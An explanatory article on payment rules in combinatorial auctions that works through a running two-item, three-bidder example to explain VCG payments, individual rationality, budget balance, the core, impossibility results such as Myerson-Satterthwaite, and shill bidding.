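# Core, budget-balance and individual-rationality constraints on payments in combinatorial auctions, and why learned mechanisms struggle to meet them

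## What does a payment rule do in a combinatorial auction?

In a combinatorial auction, bidders may bid on bundles of items as well as on single items. Estate auctioneers have run a simple version for decades. They take bids item by item, then invite bids for bundles, and sell a bundle whole if someone offers more for it than the separate bids add up to. *Introduction to Combinatorial Auctions* (Cramton, Shoham and Steinberg, 2005) describes this practice and lists more recent uses, including truckload transport, bus routes and radio spectrum. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) names Australia, Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the countries that have sold spectrum licences in such auctions, for many billions of dollars in all.

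A combinatorial auction needs an allocation rule, which uses the bids to assign bundles to bidders, and a payment rule, which uses the bids and that assignment to set what each bidder pays. The payment rule determines how the gains from the sale are divided between the seller and the winners, and it also affects what bidders find it worthwhile to bid.

### Bundles and their values

Bundle bids matter because the value of a set of items often differs from the sum of the items' separate values. Items are complements for a bidder when the set is worth more than that sum. Cramton and colleagues give the example of a left shoe and a right shoe, and a more practical one of mobile licences in two adjacent cities, which an operator may value more as a pair because its customers like to roam between them. Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, give the example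 of an airline that can use a landing slot only if it also gets a matching take-off slot. If the airport sold such slots one at a time, the airline would have to bid on the first without knowing whether it would get the second, and might end up paying for a slot it could not use.

Substitutes are the opposite case. A bidder who needs one delivery van will pay little extra for a second. Economists usually call items substitutes if raising the price of some never makes the bidder want fewer of the others.

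We will use one example throughout. A seller offers two items, A and B, to three bidders. Bidder G (for "global") offers 10 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. Bidders L1 and L2 (for "local") offer 6 for A and 7 for B, respectively. The demand test confirms that the items are complements for G. At a price of 4 for each item, G would buy both. If the price of A rises to 7, the pair costs 11, so G no longer buys B either, even though the price of B has not changed.

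With *m* items there are 2^*m* − 1 non-empty bundles, which is 3 for two items and more than a million for twenty. Nobody submits a million bids, so in practice each bidder names only the bundles it cares about, often on the understanding that it will win at most one of them.

### Utility

A bidder's utility is its value for the bundle it wins minus what it pays, and a bidder that wins nothing and pays nothing has utility 0. If L1 values A at 6 and gets it for 4, its utility is 2. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear because the payment is simply subtracted from the value. This assumption excludes a bidder that values a licence at 10 but can borrow only 8. The standard model also assumes that each bidder knows its own values, that these do not depend on what other bidders know, and that the auctioneer sees only the bids.

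When utility is quasi-linear, payments cancel out of the sum of the bidders' and seller's utilities, because the seller receives whatever the bidders pay. The value an auction creates therefore depends only on who gets which items.

### The efficient allocation, and the trouble of finding it

An allocation is efficient if no other allocation has a higher total value. In the example, there are eight ways to accept or reject the three bids. Three are impossible because they accept G's bid along with a bid that overlaps it. The remaining options are to sell nothing (total value 0), sell only to L1 (6), sell only to L2 (7), sell the pair to G (10), or sell A to L1 and B to L2 (13), which is efficient.

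Checking every set of bids works here but quickly becomes impractical as the number of bids grows. With *k* bids there are 2^*k* sets to check, which Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm, in *The Winner Determination Problem*, consider hopeless beyond about 30 bids. The winner determination problem, finding the set of compatible bids with the highest total, is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Lehmann and colleagues show that the problem stays NP-hard even when every bid equals 1, every bidder submits a single bid and every item appears in exactly two bids.

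This hardness concerns the worst case, and auctioneers mostly meet easier ones. Prasad and colleagues call solving the problem "generally a routine task" for modern integer-programming software, and their run times mostly support this. They computed one standard set of payments, which requires solving winner determination many times, for each of 400 simulated auctions with 64 or 128 items and 250 or 500 bids. This took a geometric mean of 2.7 seconds per auction and about ten minutes at worst. In a further batch that included auctions with 1,000 bids, the slowest case took more than five hours.

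### Why the winners should not simply pay their bids

The obvious payment rule charges each winner what it bid. L1 would pay 6, L2 would pay 7, and the seller would collect 13, the whole value of the allocation. But a bidder who pays its full value gains nothing from winning, so L1 has good reason to bid less. If L1 bids 4 and L2 still bids 7, their total of 11 still beats G's 10, and L1 makes a profit of 2.

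But L2 can reason in the same way. If L1 bids 4 and L2 bids 5, their bids add up to 9, so the auctioneer gives the pair to G, and the sale creates a value of 10 instead of a possible 13. Neither bid was foolish, because under this payment rule each bidder could expect to gain by guessing the other's bid and adjusting its own.

An auction is truthful, or incentive compatible, if no bidder can gain by misreporting its values, whatever the others bid. In 1961, William Vickrey found a truthful rule for selling a single item, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In Ausubel and Milgrom's example from *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, the highest bid is 10, the second-highest is 8, and the winner pays 8. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does. Bidding above its value can therefore only make it win at a loss, and bidding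 below its value can only make it miss a purchase it would have wanted.

The same idea extends to bundles. *Payment Rules through Discriminant-Based Classifiers* (Dütting, Fischer and colleagues, 2012) states the general two-part condition for an auction to be truthful. The price a bidder faces for each bundle can depend on the other bidders' reports but not on its own, and the auctioneer must give each bidder the bundle that maximizes its value minus price at those prices.

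### The VCG payment

The best-known payment rule of this kind is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, after Vickrey and two economists who generalised the idea in the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. The auctioneer chooses the efficient allocation and charges each bidder the value that its presence costs the other bidders. In symbols, bidder *i* pays

$$p_i = w(v_{-i}) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(S_j^*)$$

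Here $S_j^*$ is the bundle that bidder *j* gets in the efficient allocation, $v_j(S_j^*)$ is *j*'s reported value for it, and $w(v_{-i})$ is the highest total value the other bidders could reach if *i* were absent. The auctioneer solves winner determination once with all bidders, then once for each bidder with only that bidder removed, to find the payments.

Without L1, the seller would do best to give both items to G, for a value of 10, since L2 alone would bring only 7. With L1 present, the other bidders get a value of 7, all from L2 winning B. L1's presence therefore lowers the others' value by 10 − 7 = 3, so L1 pays 3. Likewise, without L2, G would win both items for a value of 10. With L2 present, the others get 6, from L1 winning A, so L2 pays 10 − 6 = 4. G pays nothing because it wins nothing and its presence doesn't change what the others get.

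| Bidder | Wins | Best total for the others without it | The others' total in the chosen allocation | VCG payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| L2 | B | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| G | nothing | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

Each winner's utility of 3 equals the amount it adds to the value of the best allocation, which is 13 with both L1 and L2 and 10 if either is removed.

This rule is truthful because L1 cannot gain by misreporting. L1's utility is its true value for what it wins, plus the other bidders' reported values for what they win, minus 10. L1 cannot influence the 10, which depends only on the bids of G and L2. If L1 reports honestly, the auctioneer maximises the sum of the other two terms, so a false report cannot make that sum larger.

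This holds in the example, where any bid from L1 above 3 wins A at a price of 3 and any bid below 3 loses it. If L1's true value were 2, it could still win by bidding above 3, but it would pay 3 for an item worth 2 to it. G faces a price of 13 for the pair, which is the value L1 and L2 would lose if G took it. G values the pair at only 10, so it is better off not buying it.

VCG is also almost the only payment rule that makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy (the best choice whatever the others do), always yields the efficient allocation and charges losing bidders nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom prove a version of a theorem by Bengt Holmström, which shows that no other rule has all three properties if the set of possible value functions is rich enough. Anyone who wants to replace the VCG payments must therefore give up one of these properties or know something in advance about what the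 bidders' values can be.

### Seven for what someone would pay ten for

The seller receives 3 + 4 = 7 for the two items, although G was willing to pay 10 for them. G could offer the seller 8 after the auction, and both would prefer that deal to the auction's outcome.

The shortfall arises because the auctioneer subtracts the other winner's full bid when calculating each winner's payment, even though neither winner pays its full bid. To keep the items from G, L1 and L2 must together outbid 10. L2's bid covers 7 of the 10, so L1 pays the remaining 3. L1's bid covers 6, so L2 pays 4. Higher winning bids can reduce revenue further. If L1 raised its bid from 6 to 10, it would still pay 3, but L2 would pay nothing, and revenue would fall from 7 to 3.

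Revenue can even fall to zero. *Core-Selecting Package Auctions* (Day and Milgrom, 2007) describes a sale of two identical items in which one bidder offers 10 for the pair and two others each offer 10 for a single item. The two single-item bidders win and pay nothing. The seller could raise its revenue to 10 by finding a pretext to disqualify one of them. Day and Milgrom ask the reader to imagine explaining such a result to the seller or, in a government auction, "to a skeptical public".

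Revenue is low here because the items are complements for G. Suppose G instead valued each item at 5 on its own and the pair still at 10. L1 and L2 would still win, but each would have to outbid G for a single item. Without L1, G would take A for 5 and L2 would keep B for 7, so L1 would pay 12 − 7 = 5. L2 would also pay 5, and the seller would receive 10. Ausubel and Milgrom make the same point with spectrum licences, and they show that the low-revenue problem never arises if every bidder regards the items as substitutes.

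Ausubel and Milgrom consider the problem decisive against VCG for most practical purposes. But they also report that when bidders' values are independent draws from known distributions, then under fairly mild conditions any auction that always reaches the efficient allocation in equilibrium, and charges losers nothing, brings in the same revenue on average as VCG. A cleverer payment formula would therefore not simply collect the missing 3, because bidders would bid differently under it.

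Three requirements for payments are common besides truthfulness. Individual rationality means that a truthful bidder never pays more than its value for what it wins. Budget balance means that the auctioneer pays out no more than it takes in. Payments are in the core if no group containing the seller could replace the outcome with a deal better for all its members. The VCG payments of 3 and 4 satisfy individual rationality and budget balance, but they lie outside the core because G and the seller would both gain by trading the pair at 8.

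Since no formula is ideal on every count, some researchers learn the payment rule instead. They write it as a function with adjustable parameters, often a neural network, and tune the parameters on a sample of bids until the payments do well on average by some measure, such as high revenue or little to gain from misreporting. Dütting and colleagues (2012) took the allocation rule as given and learned only the payments. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017), Dütting, Feng and colleagues trained networks for both rules at once, and Pham and colleagues now do the same for airport slots.

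## What do individual rationality and budget balance demand of the payments?

Individual rationality limits what a bidder can lose by taking part, and budget balance limits what the auctioneer can lose by running the sale. Both conditions are stronger when they must hold in every case than when they must hold only on average.

### Three forms of individual rationality

Individual rationality as defined so far is the ex post form, which must hold whatever the other bidders' values turn out to be. The weaker interim form requires only that a bidder who knows its own value, but not the others', does not expect a loss from taking part. The ex ante form requires that a bidder does not expect a loss before it learns any values, including its own.

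An entry fee shows how the three forms of individual rationality differ. Suppose the auctioneer adds 0.5 to every VCG payment and charges it to losers too. L1's value for A is 6 or 2 with equal probability, G independently offers 10 or 14 with equal probability, and L2 offers 7 as before. L1 wins only if its value is 6 and G offers 10, in which case it pays 3.5 and gains 2.5. In the other three cases it loses 0.5, so the fee breaks ex post individual rationality. L1 expects to gain 1 on average if it knows its value is 6, but is sure to lose 0.5 if it knows its value is 2, so the fee breaks interim individual rationality as well. Over all four cases L1 gains 0.25 on average, which satisfies ex ante individual rationality, but this is enough only if L1 commits to taking part before learning its value.

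### Budget balance, and the conditions as inequalities

Budget balance constrains the total payments, counting money the auctioneer pays out as negative. Unlike the strong form, the weak form allows the auctioneer to keep a surplus.

Let $v$ be everyone's true values, $S_i(v)$ participant *i*'s bundle, and $p_i(v)$ what *i* pays. The participant's utility is $u_i(v) = v_i(S_i(v)) - p_i(v)$. For a participant that owns an item at the start, $u_i$ is the gain over keeping it.

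| Condition | Inequality | Whose payments it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Ex post individual rationality | $u_i(v) \ge 0$ for every *i* and every $v$ | One participant's |
| Interim individual rationality | $\mathbb{E}_{v_{-i}}[u_i(v_i, v_{-i})] \ge 0$ for every *i* and every $v_i$ | One participant's, averaged over the others' values |
| Ex ante individual rationality | $\mathbb{E}_v[u_i(v)] \ge 0$ for every *i* | One participant's, averaged over all values |
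| Weak budget balance, ex post | $\sum_i p_i(v) \ge 0$ for every $v$ | The sum |
| Strong budget balance, ex post | $\sum_i p_i(v) = 0$ for every $v$ | The sum |
| Weak budget balance, in expectation | $\mathbb{E}_v[\sum_i p_i(v)] \ge 0$ | The average sum |
| Strong budget balance, in expectation | $\mathbb{E}_v[\sum_i p_i(v)] = 0$ | The average sum |

An auctioneer can fix a violation of individual rationality by lowering one participant's payment, regardless of what the others pay. But each cut also lowers total payments, which makes budget balance harder to meet.

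### One seller whose items cost nothing

The conflict disappears when there is a single seller who places no value on the items. If no bidder's payment is negative, the sum of payments can't be negative, so weak budget balance always holds.

VCG payments are never negative. If bidder *i* leaves, the others can still have the bundles they had before, so their best total without *i* is at least what they get with *i* present. VCG is also individually rational ex post. A bidder's utility equals the amount it adds to the best total value, which cannot be negative because the auctioneer can always give that bidder nothing.

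This result depends on the seller's costs being zero. Suppose the seller in the running example values the pair at 8 and either item alone at 0. The VCG payments are still 3 and 4, so the seller receives 7 for a pair it values at 8. Parkes, Kalagnanam and Eso (2001), in *Achieving Budget-Balance with Vickrey-Based Payment Schemes in Exchanges*, give a more extreme case, in which a seller asks 10 for two items and two buyers bid 8 for one each. Each buyer pays 2. The auctioneer's budget balances because it passes on exactly what it collects, but the seller receives only 4, which is 6 less than its asking price.

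### When the owner can misreport too

An obvious remedy is to treat the seller as another participant, with its own report and VCG payment, but this can leave the auctioneer with a deficit. Suppose a buyer values an item at 8 and its owner values it at 5. Without the buyer, the owner would keep the item, so the buyer pays 5, the value the owner loses by giving it up. Without the owner and its item, the buyer would get nothing, so VCG pays the owner 8, the value the buyer gets from the item. The auctioneer collects 5, pays out 8 and loses 3.

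The auctioneer's loss equals the whole gain from trade. VCG gives each participant a gain equal to what it adds to the total, and since neither can trade without the other, each adds the full 3. Their gains sum to 6, but the trade creates only 3, so the auctioneer must cover the other 3.

Bundles can make the loss larger. In an example from Parkes and colleagues, one seller asks 10 for A, another asks 5 for B, and two buyers offer 51 and 40 for the pair. The best trade creates 36 in value. VCG pays the sellers 46 and 41 and charges the winning buyer 40, so the auctioneer loses 47. They also show that even in a market for identical single items, VCG payments balance only by coincidence, for instance when the lowest winning bid equals the highest losing one.

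Private information makes these demands hard to meet. As Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti observe, an auctioneer who knew supply and demand could balance the budget by charging the buyer and paying the seller of each object the same price. In the example, any price between 5 and 8 would work. But if the price depends on what the traders report, the owner will overstate its value for the object and the buyer will understate its own.

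### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other payment formula solves this problem. They consider one buyer and one owner of a single object, both risk neutral with quasi-linear utility. The two traders' values are drawn independently from overlapping intervals, with positive probability density throughout each. Under these assumptions, no procedure without an outside subsidy can be interim individually rational and truthful and also trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher. "Truthful" here means only that honesty is best for each trader on average if the other is honest, which is a weaker requirement than in the rest of this subject.

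The proof calculates how much each trader must expect to gain in order to report its value honestly. A buyer with value 8 could pose as one with value 7.9, and whenever it traded it would gain 0.1 more than a real 7.9 buyer does. Its expected gain from honesty must therefore exceed the 7.9 buyer's by at least 0.1 times the 7.9 buyer's chance of trading. Adding up these steps from the lowest value determines every buyer's expected gain up to a constant, and the same reasoning applies to the owner. The steps depend only on how often each type trades, and efficient mechanisms all trade in the same cases. Any efficient mechanism must therefore give each trader the same expected gain as VCG, up to a constant, and under VCG each trader receives the entire gain from trade.

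If both values are uniform between 0 and 10, the gain from trade averages 10/6, or about 1.67. Each trader must expect that much, for a total of 3.33, but trade supplies only half of it. The constants offer no help, because a buyer with value 0 and an owner with value 10 never trade, so the mechanism cannot charge them anything without driving them away. In general, the smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible is

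$$\int_{a}^{b} \left(1-F_B(t)\right) F_S(t)\, dt$$

where $F_B$ and $F_S$ are the cumulative distributions of the buyer's and owner's values, $a$ is the buyer's lowest possible value and $b$ the owner's highest. Since this is an average, relaxing budget balance so that it need hold only in expectation does not help.

Each assumption matters. If the buyer's interval of values lies entirely above the owner's, a fixed price between the two intervals gives efficient trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example with gaps in the distributions, in which the owner's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3. Selling at 2 whenever both agree is efficient. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop quasi-linear utility and find that efficient trade is possible if the traders' utility functions do not respond too strongly to their private information.

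With two items, whether efficient trade is possible without a subsidy depends on who owns what. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) considers two traders with separate values for A, for B and for the pair. If the items are complements for both traders and one trader owns both, efficiency requires the pair to stay together, and efficient trade is again impossible without a subsidy. If each trader owns one of the complements, it can be possible, because each will pay more for the missing item than the other needs to part with it. The pattern is reversed for substitutes, although that result relies on allowing a second asset to be a burden, like a patent with maintenance fees.

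### Green and Laffont on exact balance

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed earlier that if the set of possible values is rich enough, no mechanism can be efficient, truthful whatever the others report, and strongly budget-balanced in every case. This holds even without requiring individual rationality.

Green and Laffont (1979), in *Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, recall their earlier proof that truthfulness and efficiency together force the payments into one family. Participant *i* must pay some amount $h_i(v_{-i})$ that depends only on the others' reports, minus the value the others receive. VCG is one member of the family. With *n* participants and a best total value of $w(v)$, these payments sum to zero only if

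$$\sum_i h_i(v_{-i}) = (n-1)\, w(v)$$

Each term on the left leaves out one participant's value. With only a buyer and an owner, the best total would therefore have to be the sum of one term that depends only on the buyer's value and another that depends only on the owner's.

The best total for one item is the higher of the two values, and it does not split that way. Suppose the buyer's value can be 8 or 4 and the owner's 5 or 2. If the total split, the totals for the pairs (8, 5) and (4, 2) would have the same sum as those for (8, 2) and (4, 5), since each value appears once in both sets of pairs. The sums are 8 + 4 = 12 and 8 + 5 = 13.

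*A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Laffont and Maskin, 1980) turned this requirement into a test on derivatives for groups deciding how large a public project should be. Exact balance is never possible with two participants and sufficiently varied preferences, but it is possible with three or more for one family of quadratic preferences. In that family, the total value contains only products of two participants' parameters, so each term omits at least one participant's parameter.

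This result still allows a surplus, which in an ordinary auction is the seller's revenue. The surplus matters more when nobody is supposed to profit, as when a community shares out public resources. In *Learning Optimal Redistribution Mechanisms Through Neural Networks*, Manisha, Jawahar and Gujar (2018) train networks to return as much of the VCG surplus as possible in such settings.

### Giving up some trades

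Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out how much trade has to be lost between one buyer and one owner. If both values are uniform between 0 and 10, the best procedure trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the owner's by at least 2.5, which preserves about 84% of the possible gains. A simple bargaining game achieves this in one of its equilibria. Both traders name a price at once, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In that equilibrium, a buyer with value 8 offers about 6.17, an owner with value 5 asks about 5.83, and they trade at 6. A buyer with value 7 would offer 5.5 and fail to trade with that owner, although a trade would have created a value of 2.

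With many traders the loss can be much smaller. McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, designed a truthful auction for identical items that loses at most one worthwhile trade when each buyer wants one item and each owner has one. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, describe the steps. The auctioneer ranks buyers from highest value to lowest and owners from lowest to highest, and finds the last pair, number *k*, in which the buyer's value is at least the owner's. The auctioneer averages the values of the next buyer and the next owner. If that average lies between the two values in pair *k*, the first *k* pairs trade at that price. Otherwise pair *k* drops out, the remaining buyers pay the dropped buyer's value, and the remaining owners receive the dropped owner's value.

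Suppose the buyers' values are 9, 8 and 4 and the owners' are 2, 5 and 7. The last pair worth trading is 8 and 5. The next pair, 4 and 7, averages 5.5, which lies between 5 and 8, so both trades go ahead at that price. If the third owner's value were 14, the average would be 9, which is more than the second buyer would pay. The pair with values 8 and 5 would then drop out, the first buyer would pay 8, the first owner would receive 5, and the auctioneer would keep 3. The gains from trade would be 7 instead of 10.

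Because the dropped trade is the least valuable, the auction always achieves at least 1 − 1/*k* of the possible gains. For a single pair with no other traders, that guarantee is zero, and no trade takes place. Segal-Halevi and colleagues note that the auctioneer can keep nearly all the remaining gains as surplus. Their version uses one price for everybody and sometimes excludes an owner by lottery. This gives strong budget balance, but the 1 − 1/*k* guarantee then holds only on average.

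### Giving up voluntary participation

The expected-externality mechanism of Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet keeps both efficiency and exact budget balance. Each participant receives the expected value that its report brings to the others, and the others fund that payment. Reporting honestly is then best on average, but no longer best for every possible set of reports from the others.

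For one buyer with value *b* and one owner with value *s*, both uniform between 0 and 10, the buyer pays the owner $(b^2 - s^2)/20$ plus a fixed amount under the rule. If the fixed amount is 2.5, each trader expects to gain 0.83 before learning their value, so ex ante individual rationality holds. But with values of 8 and 5, the owner receives 4.45 for an item they value at 5, which violates ex post individual rationality.

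Interim individual rationality fails too, a problem Myerson and Satterthwaite raise about this mechanism in general. An owner with value 10 will never sell but still expects to pay 0.83, as does a buyer with value 0. Their expected losses total 1.67, which equals the subsidy that efficient trade would have needed. The mechanism therefore suits traders who sign up before they know their values or who cannot refuse to take part.

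### Giving up exact truthfulness

Parkes and colleagues treat budget balance and individual rationality as fixed and stay as close to VCG as they can. Their exchange picks the best trades according to the bids and starts by charging everyone exactly what they bid, which leaves the auctioneer holding the whole surplus $V^*$. It then hands the surplus back as discounts $\Delta_i$. VCG would give participant *i* the discount $\Delta_i^{VCG}$, the amount by which its presence raises the surplus, but these discounts usually add up to too much. The exchange instead chooses discounts that are as close as possible to the VCG ones, subject to

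$$\sum_i \Delta_i \le V^*, \qquad 0 \le \Delta_i \le \Delta_i^{VCG}$$

The bound on the sum gives budget balance, and nonnegative discounts mean no participant pays more than it bid or receives less than it asked.

The rule depends on how one measures "close". Ordinary squared distance leads to the Threshold rule, which cuts every VCG discount by the same amount, but never below zero, until the discounts add up to no more than the gains from trade. For the buyer at 8 and the owner at 5, each discount falls from 3 to 1.5, and they trade at 6.5. In the example that cost the auctioneer 47, the sellers receive 28 and 23 and the buyer pays its full 51.

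The rule is not truthful, because the owner can raise the price from 6.5 to 7 by asking 6 instead of 5. Parkes and colleagues simulated exchanges in which 5 to 20 participants traded bundles. They estimated that traders would misstate their values by 22% under the Threshold rule and by 48% with no discounts. The exchange would reach 86% of the possible value under the Threshold rule and 58% with no discounts. They assumed that everyone misstates every bid by the same percentage, so the ranking of the rules is more reliable than the figures.

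### Spending limits

A bidder may also have a budget $B_i$, the most it can pay however much it values the bundle, which adds the condition $p_i(v) \le B_i$. Like individual rationality, this condition applies to a single bidder's payment, whereas budget balance applies to the auctioneer's total.

Spending limits violate the assumption of quasi-linear utility, so VCG loses many of its guarantees. *Core-Stability in Assignment Markets with Financially Constrained Buyers* (Batziou, Bichler and Fichtl, 2022) shows that even when each bidder wants only one item, no mechanism can be truthful and always produce a core outcome without extra conditions.

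Budget limits also change which outcomes belong to the core. Suppose L1 can spend at most 2 and L2 at most 3. They still value the items at 13 in total, but they can pay the seller only 5, so G can make the seller better off by offering 6. Only a sale to G is now in the core, so the core outcome creates a value of 10 instead of 13. *Competitive Equilibria in Combinatorial Exchanges with Financially Constrained Buyers* (Bichler and Waldherr, 2018) describes a similar loss in an exchange, where the gains from trade fall from 15 to 9.

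In an exchange, spending limits can leave the core empty. In another of Bichler and Waldherr's examples, one seller offers item A and another offers item B. One buyer values the pair at 10 but can spend only 3, and another values either item at 4 but can spend only 2. If the first buyer gets the pair, at least one seller receives 1.5 or less, and the second buyer can offer that seller more. If the second buyer gets an item, the sellers receive at most 2 in total, and the first buyer can offer them 3. Without the limits, the first buyer could pay 4 for each item, and no group could do better by trading separately.

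The computation also gets harder, though much less so with a single seller, because the auctioneer can then lower each bid to the bidder's limit, solve winner determination on the lowered bids, and compute core payments from them. Bichler and Waldherr prove that finding the best core outcome in an exchange is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-hard. Even checking a proposed outcome requires searching for a group that could do better, which is itself a hard problem.

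They tested their method on simulated airport-slot exchanges, with 50 cases of each size, allowing five minutes per case. With 11 participants and 24 slots, it finished only 3 of the 50 cases. When it searched only for blocking coalitions of up to three members, it solved all 50 in under four seconds on average, but just 2 of the outcomes were stable against larger groups.

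## What does it mean for payments to be in the core?

Individual rationality limits each bidder's payment, and budget balance limits the total. The core also requires every group of winners to pay, in total, at least the value that the remaining bidders lose because that group wins.

With a single item, the core is a range of prices. If the two highest bids are 10 and 8, every price from 8 to 10 is in the core. Below 8, the second bidder could offer the seller more, and above 10, the winner would be better off not buying. Bundles make the core more complicated because a bidder may need partners to make the seller a better offer, and some of those partners may be current winners.

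### Coalition values and blocking

Economists treat the auction as a cooperative game, in which any group of participants may leave and trade among themselves. A group's coalition value is the highest total value its members can create by trading with each other. A group without the seller has nothing to trade, so its value is 0. For a set *C* of bidders, let $w(C)$ be the value of the coalition of *C* and the seller. In the running example, $w$ is 6 for L1, 7 for L2, 10 for G, and 13 for L1 and L2 together. Adding L1 to G leaves the value at 10, because both want A.

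A group is a blocking coalition if its coalition value exceeds the sum of its members' current utilities. Members can pay one another, so they can divide the excess so that each is better off. Under the VCG payments of 3 and 4, the seller's utility is 7 and G's is 0, but their coalition value is 10, so they block the outcome.

Let *N* be the set of all bidders, $R$ the seller's revenue and $u_i$ bidder *i*'s utility. An outcome is in the core if

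$$R + \sum_{i \in N} u_i = w(N), \qquad R + \sum_{j \in C} u_j \ge w(C) \text{ for every } C \subseteq N, \qquad u_i \ge 0 \text{ for every } i$$

The equation holds only if the allocation is efficient, since otherwise all the participants together could do better. The last condition, individual rationality, is part of the core because a single bidder also counts as a coalition.

### The conditions as limits on payments

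An auctioneer needs these conditions in terms of payments. The seller's utility is the sum of all payments, and the utility of a bidder *j* in *C* is $v_j(S_j^*) - p_j$. When we add these up for the seller and *C*, the payments made by members of *C* cancel, because the seller receives exactly what they pay. Only the payments of bidders outside *C* remain, and the core condition becomes

$$\sum_{i \notin C} p_i \;\ge\; w(C) - \sum_{j \in C} v_j(S_j^*)$$

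The right-hand side is the most value *C* could get from the seller's items minus what *C* gets in the chosen allocation, which is the value its members lose because the other bidders are there. Prasad and colleagues call core payments "group VCG prices" because VCG applies the same formula to one bidder at a time.

*Exploring Leximin Principle for Fair Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2023) counts $2^n + n$ conditions for *n* bidders, one for each set *C* and one for each bidder's individual rationality. The running example has 11, three of them for individual rationality. Of the other eight, these four are enough, because the rest follow from them:

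| Set *C* joining the seller | $w(C)$ | *C*'s value in the chosen allocation | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 10 | 0 | $p_1 + p_2 \ge 10$ |
| G and L2 | 10 | 7 | $p_1 \ge 3$ |
| G and L1 | 10 | 6 | $p_2 \ge 4$ |
| L1 and L2 | 13 | 13 | $p_G \ge 0$ |

G wins nothing, so it pays 0, the most that individual rationality allows. L1 pays between 3 and 6, and L2 between 4 and 7. The lower limits are the VCG payments. In general, no bidder can pay less in the core than under VCG, because when *C* contains everyone except winner *i*, the right-hand side of the core condition is *i*'s VCG payment.

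The VCG payments violate only the joint condition, since 3 + 4 is less than 10. Plotted as points $(p_1, p_2)$, the core is a triangle with corners at (3, 7), (6, 4) and (6, 7). Fritsch, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Relationship Between Core Constraints and Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, draw the same kind of triangle for an almost identical auction in which the global bidder offers 9. They point out that the joint condition makes the one-winner conditions redundant. In our example, L2 never pays more than 7, so the payments can add up to 10 only if L1 pays at least 3.

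A one-winner condition matters when a winner has a close rival for its own item. Suppose a fourth bidder offers 5 for A alone. Without L1, the auctioneer could sell A to the newcomer and B to L2 for a total value of 12, so L1 must now pay at least 12 − 7 = 5. The VCG payments are now 5 and 4, but they are still outside the core because they total only 9.

The minimum-revenue core is the set of core payments with the smallest total. In the original example it is the side of the triangle from (3, 7) to (6, 4), where the seller receives exactly 10. With the fourth bidder it shrinks to the part from (5, 5) to (6, 4). L1 and L2 share a surplus of 13 − 10 = 3 in both cases, and each point on the segment divides it differently. At (3, 7), for example, L1 gains 3 and L2 gains nothing. A core-selecting payment rule always produces core payments, and most such rules in practice choose a point in the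 minimum-revenue core.

### When the VCG payments are in the core

Payments can be in the core with L1 paying its VCG price of 3, but only if L2 pays its full bid of 7. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that every bidder's VCG utility is the highest it can get in the core. Bidder *i* can get this much if the other bidders get nothing and the seller gets the rest, which is $w(N \setminus \{i\})$. This outcome is in the core because no coalition can block it. A coalition without *i* is worth at most $w(N \setminus \{i\})$, which the seller already receives. The members of a coalition that includes *i* and the seller already receive $w(N)$ in total, and no coalition can be worth more.

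Different bidders usually do best at different core points. If a single core point is best for all of them, it is the VCG outcome. Otherwise, the seller earns less under VCG than under any core payments.

Ausubel and Milgrom also show that the VCG payments are in the core, whichever bidders take part, exactly when each bidder adds no more value to a coalition than to any smaller coalition within it. L1 breaks this condition because it adds nothing to the seller and G but adds 3 once L2 has joined them. The condition always holds if every bidder regards the items as substitutes. If one bidder does not, and the others might value bundles at any sums of single-item values, then with enough bidders some combination of values puts the VCG payments outside the core.

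### Revenue that the losing bids support

The simplest reason to want core payments is that the seller never turns down a better offer. *Core-competitive Auctions* (Goel, Khani and Paes Leme, 2015) explains this for bidders who each want one thing. An outcome is outside the core when some losers could pay the seller more than it receives from the winners they would displace. A seller who learned of such an offer would have good reason to cancel the sale and deal with those losers directly.

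Ausubel and Milgrom defend the core as a standard for competitive revenue by imagining brokers who compete to hire the participants. Each broker keeps the value its group creates and pays the members' wages. In equilibrium, no broker makes a loss, and none could profit by hiring a different group. The wages that satisfy both conditions are exactly the core utilities.

With one seller, core payments also satisfy weak budget balance, because they are at least as high as the VCG payments, which are never negative. They also cover the seller's costs, because the seller alone is a coalition and could block a sale at a loss. In the example from Parkes and colleagues, a seller asks 10 for two items and receives 4 under VCG. The core requires the buyers to pay at least 10 in total.

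### Bidding under several names

Core payments also limit what a bidder can gain by bidding under several false identities, known as shills. Suppose L1 and L2 were one company that values A at 6 and B at 7. In a VCG auction, it would pay 10 for the pair under its own name, because that is what G would lose, but only 3 + 4 = 7 under two names.

Even a bidder with low values can exploit VCG like this. In an example adapted from Ausubel and Milgrom, G's only rival values A and B at 2 each and would lose if it bid honestly. If it instead enters under two names and bids 10 for each item, it wins both. Each name pays nothing because the other name's bid already matches G's bid of 10. In the core, the two names would have to pay at least 10 in total, which is more than the 4 the items are worth to the rival.

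Day and Milgrom prove that an auction that chooses the efficient allocation for the reported values is core-selecting if and only if no bidder can ever earn more than its VCG utility by using shills.

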